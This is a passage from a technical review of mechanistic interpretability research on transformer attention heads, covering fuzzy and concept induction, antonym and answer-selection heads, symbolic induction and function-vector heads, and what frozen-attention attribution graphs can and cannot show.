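A more specialised head could go completely undetected. Suppose a head matches vowel sounds only at the ends of lines, and 2% of the exact matches in a sample of text occur there. If the head puts 0.9 of its attention on the right token in those cases and none in the others, its score is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. On random tokens, which have no lines of verse, it might score zero.

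One estimate suggests that the gap is large. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended in passages from four novels. The measurement excluded tokens that absorb attention when a head has nothing to move. Of the remaining attention, 1.7% went to the token after the last occurrence of the current token. Another 1.7% went to tokens that followed a similar internal state in a middle layer, rather than the same token. Internal states could be similar for many reasons besides one shared property, so this is only a rough guide to how common fuzzy induction is.

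Some heads in Mistral are hard to classify as literal or fuzzy. Oskin found 13, all in layers 15 to 22, that consistently help to predict the next word by finding an earlier copy of the current token and promoting what followed it. All 13 attend more strongly when a longer sequence matches, as literal heads would, but they often select among several earlier copies using something other than the preceding tokens. For example, they completed "said the" using "said my convict to the sergeant", from hundreds of tokens earlier. In about a tenth of the cases where the copying rule applied, the heads were right and a rule that picks the longest exact match was wrong. In roughly four fifths of those, the token just before the selected copy did not match the token just before the current one. A token-based score would count these heads as making a literal match but would not capture how they selected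 it.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies ten "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concludes from their low prefix-matching and copying scores that they are not induction heads. The same heads carry an opinion even when it shares no tokens with the answer it implies. The low scores are good evidence against literal copying, but they can't rule out a match on meaning.

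### What a frozen-attention graph would show

If only the match is fuzzy, a frozen-attention graph should look the same as for literal induction. This is an inference from how the method works, since Luger and colleagues didn't build such graphs for their fuzzy heads. The graph would have an edge from the line break after "dream" to a "say a line break" feature at "gleam", and the same kind of edge if the earlier word had also been "gleam". The two sound features affect only the attention score, so the graph omits their role.

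With literal induction, a reader can often guess why the head attended where it did, even though the graph leaves this out. The prompt contains "Aunt" twice, and the graph shows copying from the word after the first one. The reason is harder to guess with a rhyme, because "dream" and "gleam" share a vowel sound, but also the spelling of that vowel, a final consonant and a position at the end of a line. The graph would show which line break the head copied, so in a longer poem a reader might notice that it always came from a rhyming line, but still couldn't tell which of the shared properties mattered.

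A toy example shows how edits could help. The text is "dream", a line break, then "pale stars gleam", and the invented numbers are the same as for "Aunt Sally", with an attention score of 6 for a match and 1 otherwise. The table gives the logits the head adds to a line break when another word replaces "dream".

| First word | Frozen attention | Head that matches the "ee" sound | Head that matches the letters "ea" |
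| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dream | 4.87 | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| gleam | 4.87 | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| scheme | 4.87 | 4.87 | 1.00 |
| bread | 4.87 | 1.00 | 4.87 |
| night | 4.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing "dream" to "night" would show that the first word matters, but not whether the head matches its sound or its spelling. To separate the two, a researcher could try "scheme", which rhymes with "gleam" but is spelled differently, and "bread", which shares the "ea" but doesn't rhyme. The researcher would need to have thought of that distinction already. Luger and colleagues don't report this kind of swap for the "gleam" head. Their features are labelled as sounds, but people choose such labels by looking at examples, and English words that rhyme often share their spelling, so a feature labelled as a sound could be responding to spelling.

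Hanna and Ameisen came closest to a test by building frozen-attention graphs for rhyming couplets in Qwen-3 models. In one couplet, the first line ends with "stayed" and the model ends the second with "laid". The graph shows features for the "-ayed" sound at the end of the first line activating similar features in the second line, which lead to "laid". The researchers had to run separate experiments, with attention free to change, to find out why heads attended to the end of the first line.

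They suspected that features for "near the end of a line" act on the queries and features for "end of a line" act on the keys. They tested this on couplets that the models had rhymed successfully. Strongly reversing either group of features cut the share that still rhymed to below 20% in every model except the smallest. Reversing features can have side effects, so they also tested the attention directly. They chose the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line depended most on the "near the end" features, and redirected that attention to the start of the text. The share that still rhymed again fell well below 100%, but by less than when they reversed the features.

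In these couplets, the heads match on line position and carry the sound in their output, so the frozen graph at least shows that sound is involved. The "gleam" head uses sound as part of the match and outputs only a line break, so its frozen graph would contain much less evidence that sound is involved, unless a sound feature also affected the prediction by another route.

### Is the fuzziness only in the match?

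The attributions are decent evidence that the "gleam" head's OV circuit copies literally on this one text. They don't establish a general rule for fuzzy induction. Luger and colleagues list what their other fuzzy heads match, but they fully break down only the "gleam" head into query, key, value and output features.

A line break is also easy to copy, because a head would promote it whether it copied the exact token or the idea of ending a line. Matches across languages would be a harder test. In the made-up text "I drink water. Ich trinke", a fuzzy match between "trinke" and "drink" could lead the head to "water", but the right continuation is "Wasser". If the head copies literally, a later layer has to translate the word. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues studied had a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal copying head, and it didn't always raise the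 logit of the right word directly. They guessed that later layers process its output further. The head might also do some of the translating itself, as concept induction heads seem to do when they copy a word's meaning.

Other heads do carry abstract content. McLaughlin and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B for words that rhyme with a given word, and looked for the component that most influenced the answer. The top component was a head with an effect of 0.48, on a scale where 1 would mean full control, and the next component scored 0.19. The head attends to the given word and promotes tokens that sound similar, even in other scripts, such as an Arabic letter pronounced "sh" for "plush". The prompt specifies which word to rhyme with, so this isn't induction, but it shows that an OV circuit can carry information about sound. *What's the plan?* (2026) found two heads in Gemma2 9B that similarly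 carry rhyme information from the end of one line into the next.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a mechanism in which both the match and the output are abstract. Suppose a prompt contains several groups of three words, and the third word always repeats the first. Early heads label each word by its role in the group. "Symbolic induction heads" then find the pattern in the roles and predict the next role, and later heads look up the word with that role. The symbolic induction heads were distinct from the model's ordinary induction heads, whereas the fuzzy heads of Olsson and colleagues also did ordinary induction. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reproduced part of this mechanism in transformers trained from scratch on a similar task. These transformers developed a two-stage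 version.

Fuzzy matching may also have a limited range. Oskin hid a fact and three similar decoys in a long document, then asked about the fact either by name or through a description that shared no content words with it. When the fact was about a thousand tokens away, the models correctly answered at least 90% of the questions that used a description. At 32,000 tokens or more, they answered at most 16%, and a model with 70 billion parameters did no better. When the question used the exact name, Mistral-7B still answered about 90% correctly at 32,000 tokens. Answering these questions differs from continuing a pattern, but both require matching different words. If the limit carries over, fuzzy induction would work within a poem or a short list but rarely across a whole book.

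More examples are now fairly easy to find. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that people can browse over 36,000 attention heads from 37 models with the tool that Luger and colleagues used. Researchers could look for more fuzzy matches using attention patterns alone. To find out whether those heads also copy literally, they would need to break down the heads' outputs, preferably on texts where the exact word and the right continuation differ.

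## Copying whole words and selecting answers

Literal copying is not enough when the right continuation differs from the word the model has to find. For example, a prompt might list ten French words, ending with "saumons", and then their English translations, stopping right after "10." where the last translation should go. The model has to find "saumons" and produce "salmon", so it needs the word's meaning rather than its spelling.

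In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe concept induction heads, which are attention heads that seem to move such meanings. They propose that models copy meaningful text by two routes at once. Token induction heads move one token at a time, as in literal induction, while concept induction heads move whole words. The idea comes from psychologists who study reading and think that people both turn letters into sounds and recognise whole words. Some brain injuries leave only whole-word recognition intact, and one patient with such an injury read "canary" as "parrot".

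### The second token of a word

To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues used words that the tokeniser splits, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". One prompt has some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again followed by "w". In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace the whole first half, so "waxwing" no longer appears there. The researchers took a head's output just before the last "w" in the original prompt and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted one. The head's score is the average change in the probability of the word's second token, $c_2$, over a set of words $\mathcal{C}$:

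$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big( P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, with the head's output inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted}) \Big)$$

A head that moves only the next token should promote "w" but not "ax". If "ax" becomes more likely one step later, the head has probably moved more of the word. To find token induction heads, the researchers replaced the words with random tokens and measured the probability of the first random token.

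They scored every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, using 1,024 names and similar phrases. Few heads scored highly on both measures. Single heads had small effects. Llama-2-7b's top concept head raised the second token's probability by only about 0.1 percentage points, although this was about ten times the next head's effect. Some heads also promoted the second of several random tokens, but their strongest effects were at most a third as large. This suggests that concept heads favour meaningful units, but it is weak evidence that any one head carries a complete meaning.

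The two kinds of head also attend to different positions. When a model is about to copy "windowpane" (split into "window", "p" and "ane"), its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane", where the model has read the whole word. In Llama-2-7b, a head's token-copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with its attention to the next token to copy. Concept copying had only a moderate correlation, 0.44, with attention to the word's last token, and some heads attend to both positions.

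Attention to a word's last token is harder to explain than literal induction. The standard circuit matches on the token just before the attended one. But the token before "ane" is "p", and the token that preceded the whole word is three places back. This distance varies with word length, so a head that always attends a fixed distance back couldn't supply the match. Perhaps the model gathers information about a word at its last token, including what came before the word. Feucht and colleagues didn't trace this step.

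### Removing one route at a time

The researchers then gave the models prompts like the French one, with 1,024 prompts per task. They removed the highest-scoring heads of one kind by replacing their outputs with averages over unrelated text. The results for Llama-2-7b fit the two-route account well:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translating into English | Much worse | Little change |
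| Giving synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Little change |
| Capitalising English words | Little change | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Fails |

The model can still copy English words after either removal because each route can do it alone. The contrast is weaker for single-token words, where token heads may also help with translation.

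Removing 32 token heads also made the models paraphrase text they would normally have copied. After seeing a sentence twice, Llama-2-7b reordered its clauses on the third repetition and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b turned a short Python loop into an equivalent single line. These examples are striking, but the researchers chose to remove 32 heads because this showed the effect without stopping the copying altogether. Only Llama-3-8b's rewritten code was correct.

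The separation is less clear in the other models. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so its two routes may not have fully separated. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also hurt the copying of nonsense tokens. The case for two independent routes is therefore strongest for the Llama models.

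### A meaning without a language

If concept heads move meanings, their outputs should work in any language. To test this, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The inserted outputs changed which word the model translated but not the language it translated into. The researchers found similar results in Llama-3-8b and with other languages.

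The output language seems to depend more on function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. Inserting these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made Llama-2-7b answer in English without changing the meaning. The same experiment failed to change Chinese into Italian, so the separation of roles between heads isn't equally clear for every pair of languages.

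*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) uses the weights of concept heads to study the meanings they move. It adds up the OV circuits of the top $k$ concept heads to make a "concept lens":

$$L = \sum_{h \in C_k} W_O^h W_V^h$$

Multiplying a residual-stream vector by $L$ extracts the information these heads would copy from that position. Like a graph with frozen attention, the lens describes what the heads move but not where they attend.

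Nobody seems to have published a frozen-attention graph of concept induction heads, but one can infer roughly what it would contain. For the French list, it should have an edge from a feature for salmon, at the last token of "saumons", to features that promote "salmon". If the features had good labels, a reader would see that the model copied the word's meaning and expressed it in English. The graph wouldn't explain why the heads attended to "saumons" instead of "chiens" ("dogs"), which is also on the list. They could have matched the number "10" or found the word after the French equivalent of the ninth English word, and either method would give the same edge.

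A graph might also separate the two routes when a model copies an English word such as "windowpane", because token heads read from "window" and concept heads from "ane". For a one-token word, both routes would start at the same position. The reader would then have to tell them apart by whether the features represented spelling or meaning, or by head loadings, which an ordinary graph doesn't include.

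### From "small" to "large"

Some heads change the content they move. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand" ("large"). The published frozen-attention graph has edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but it does not show what causes this transformation. Kamath and colleagues suspected that "opposite heads" reverse the meaning of whatever they attend to, but that would not explain how such heads become active on this prompt and not whenever "petit" appears.

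Using head loadings, the researchers traced the edges to a limited set of heads. QK attribution then showed that "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side contribute to the attention. When they suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. Kamath and colleagues conclude that at least two mechanisms contribute to the attention.

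Independent evidence that a head's OV circuit can reverse meanings comes from *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, which tested the weights of 13 open models on 54 pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". For each word, it computed which of the 108 words a head would promote most if it attended to that word. The best head in Pythia-1b chose the listed opposite a little over 60% of the time, and some of its mistakes were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud". By visual inspection, 11 of the 13 models had heads like this.

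The largest eigenvalues of these heads' OV circuits are mostly negative, whereas Elhage and colleagues found mostly positive ones in copying heads. This suggests a simple mechanism. Suppose "small" is the sum of a vector $c$ for the category of size and a vector $d$ for smallness, and "large" is $c - d$. A circuit that keeps $c$ and reverses $d$ turns one word into the other:

$$W_{OV}(c + d) = c - d$$

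Changing the reversed directions to try to confirm this gave inconclusive results. Removing the top antonym head did more damage than removing any other single head in only two of the four models tested, so other heads also contribute.

The OV circuit of such a head is the same on every prompt, so something has to keep the head from reversing every adjective it could attend to. In Haiku, the "opposite" features seem to do this by raising attention to the adjective. The frozen graph shows the reversal, so it explains more here than it does for "Aunt Sally", where it shows only "Sally" becoming "say Sally". But it doesn't show that the word "contraire" turns the reversal on, because that effect works through attention.

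### How the model finds the right option

In a multiple-choice question, the model may copy only a letter, and choosing the letter is the hard part. When asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answered "B". Ameisen and colleagues' graph has edges to the answer from the "B" token and from a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

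The researchers also found three features that were active on the correct option and affected the answer. They proposed that the model copies "B" to the position of "1945" and marks that position as correct. A head at the end of the prompt would then attend to the marked position and retrieve the "B" stored there. They also considered that the model might instead give "B" and "1945" a shared tag, called a binding ID, and use it to attend directly to "B".

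Kamath and colleagues' attributions support the idea of a mark. A fairly small set of heads carried the edges. Their attention came partly from an interaction between a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key-side "correct answer" feature. A query-side bias also interacted with "correct answer" features, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even when there is no multiple-choice question.

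To test this, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features at option B, and in some runs also added them at A or C. The model's answer changed. The intervention covered every token from the start of one option's content to the start of the next option's. For option B, this included the label "(C)", so the test doesn't show which token marks the answer as correct. The attributions also don't fully explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct. Features for the end of World War II, in the question and at "1945", seem to contribute, but error nodes hide the connections between positions.

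### The same word through different heads

A frozen-attention explanation sometimes leaves out which head carried an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

The "Yes" came from a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" from a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both received strong input from features at "banana", many of them generic noun features. These input features differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. A graph that sums over all heads would therefore show information moving from "banana" in both cases without explaining why the answers differed.

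The difference was in two kinds of attention head. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't. Each kind has an OV circuit that turns the information it receives into a signal for the corresponding answer. On the yellow prompt, the researchers weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature on the query side of these heads. The discordance heads began to attend to "banana", the concordance heads attended to it less, and the answer changed to "No". Changing a "No" to a "Yes" took a stronger intervention on the concordance heads, perhaps because several of them respond to different aspects of a statement.

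The same heads seem to check sums. When Haiku judges whether 18 + 5 = 23, a feature for numbers that differ by five matches the "5" and raises the attention of the concordance heads. If the "5" is replaced with "6", the discordance heads attend more. In both this example and the banana one, the model's answer depends on whether two things match, and frozen-attention explanations leave out that match.

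### One job or many?

Luger and colleagues took one of the heads that select multiple-choice answers and examined it on a broad sample of text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. In the examples they broke down into features, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant, whether the model was choosing an answer, labelling the sentiment of a text or continuing a dialogue between two speakers. The OV circuit always copied what the attended position stored, much as in induction. The query represented the kind of content the model was about to produce, and the key represented content with the corresponding mark.

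The head could be doing one general job or several unrelated ones. The researchers first plotted its queries, keys and outputs in the few dimensions where they vary most. The points formed one continuous cloud. For the head that joins the halves of years, the points had formed separate clusters for its three behaviours. The single cloud is weak evidence for one general job, since the behaviours could be distinct in dimensions that the plot leaves out.

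The features themselves point the other way. Each kind of text activates a different set, and the multiple-choice query feature never occurs together with the sentiment key feature. To see whether the head nevertheless treats these features alike, the researchers multiplied them by its key weights and compared the results:

$$\cos\big(W_K v_f,\; W_K v_g\big)$$

The features closest to the "correct answer" feature by this measure also marked relevant content, although they were nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream. The same was true on the query side. In the year-joining head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

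Some closeness is inevitable with so many features. If a head's keys had 128 dimensions, for example, any given direction would have a cosine similarity above 0.4 with the nearest of ten million random directions. The shared theme is therefore better evidence than the closeness. But "relevant content" is a broad theme, and someone looking for it could find it in many features.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head performs one function, but they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on new text. A useful experiment would add the sentiment mark to a multiple-choice prompt and check whether the head attends to it. If it did, that would favour a single general comparison. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a literal induction head doesn't match "Aunt" with "the token after 'Uncle'" either, yet people usually describe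 it as performing one function.

Only the multiple-choice case has a published frozen-attention graph. For the sentiment and dialogue examples, a graph would presumably show which label or name the model copied. It would omit the mark that made this content relevant, and without knowing that mark, one can't decide whether the head has a single function.

### Copying a role

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports experiments in which the copied content is more abstract than a word's meaning. The prompts had groups of three words that followed one of two rules. Under the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. For instance, after "cup lamp cup", "pear road pear" and "sun leaf", the answer is "sun". Llama3-70B got 95% of such problems right after two complete examples, even though the words were random.

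To separate a word from its role, the researchers compared groups such as "cup lamp cup" and "lamp cup cup". Both end in "cup", but its role is A in the first and B in the second. Moving a head's output between the two prompts can change the answer only if the output carries information about the role. These swaps identified three kinds of head. The last column of the table is an inference about frozen-attention graphs, since the researchers didn't build any.

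| Head | Where it attends | What it moves | In a frozen graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol abstraction head | From the third word of a group to the matching word | That word's place in the group | The place, but not the match |
| Symbolic induction head | From the end of the prompt to the third words of earlier groups | The role, A or B | The role, but not its effect on later attention |
| Retrieval head | From the end of the prompt to "sun" | The word "sun" | An edge from "sun" to the answer |

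The role affects the answer through the retrieval head's query, so pruning would remove a feature for "the next role is A" unless it also affected the answer in another way. The graph could show only the copying of "sun", as it would if the model always copied the first word of the last group.

Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all of the model's heads were gone. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores, so the symbolic induction heads are mostly not token induction heads. Their outputs still contain some information about the particular words, so they aren't purely abstract.

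Another model may solve the same problem without these steps. The small transformers in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. At the end of the prompt, they kept the two words of the unfinished group in separate subspaces, then rotated these subspaces or left them unchanged, depending on the rule. This moved the right word into the part of the residual stream that determines the output. If MLP layers rotate the subspaces, a frozen graph might show more of this mechanism.

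Varied training data mattered more than the architecture. When the researchers swapped the role of the third word inside the model, the answer switched to the other rule almost every time if the vocabulary had at least 500 words. With 50 words, the answer never switched, at least when the model had only just learned the task. MLP-only networks showed similar signs of using roles, so attention isn't essential for this kind of abstraction.

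### Function vectors as a rival to induction

Symbolic induction heads overlap much more with function-vector heads. The correlation between the two scores was 0.82 in Llama3-70B, and the researchers regard the two types as essentially the same heads. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the heads that produce function vectors attend mostly to the answers in a prompt's worked examples, which resembles induction. But several of these heads don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

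Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with token induction heads in 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To get a head's function-vector score, they averaged its output over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap.

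The two scores are still related, because function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90% of heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then removed function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads hurt performance on tasks with ten worked examples only about as much as removing random heads did, while removing the function-vector heads hurt it a lot.

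This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues' argument that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning because the two studies largely measured different abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in the models with at least 345 million parameters.

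Induction may also help models develop the other mechanism. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then fell. No head changed in the other direction. Similarly, Feucht and colleagues found that some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b first had high scores for copying tokens. These results don't show that models need induction heads to develop the later ones, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

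Their result is also weak evidence against concept induction, because they identified induction heads using repeated random tokens. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues studied, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score. Removing function-vector heads could therefore remove some concept copying too. The evidence shows that larger models' use of worked examples depends little on literal induction, but it doesn't rule out a larger role for heads that copy meanings.
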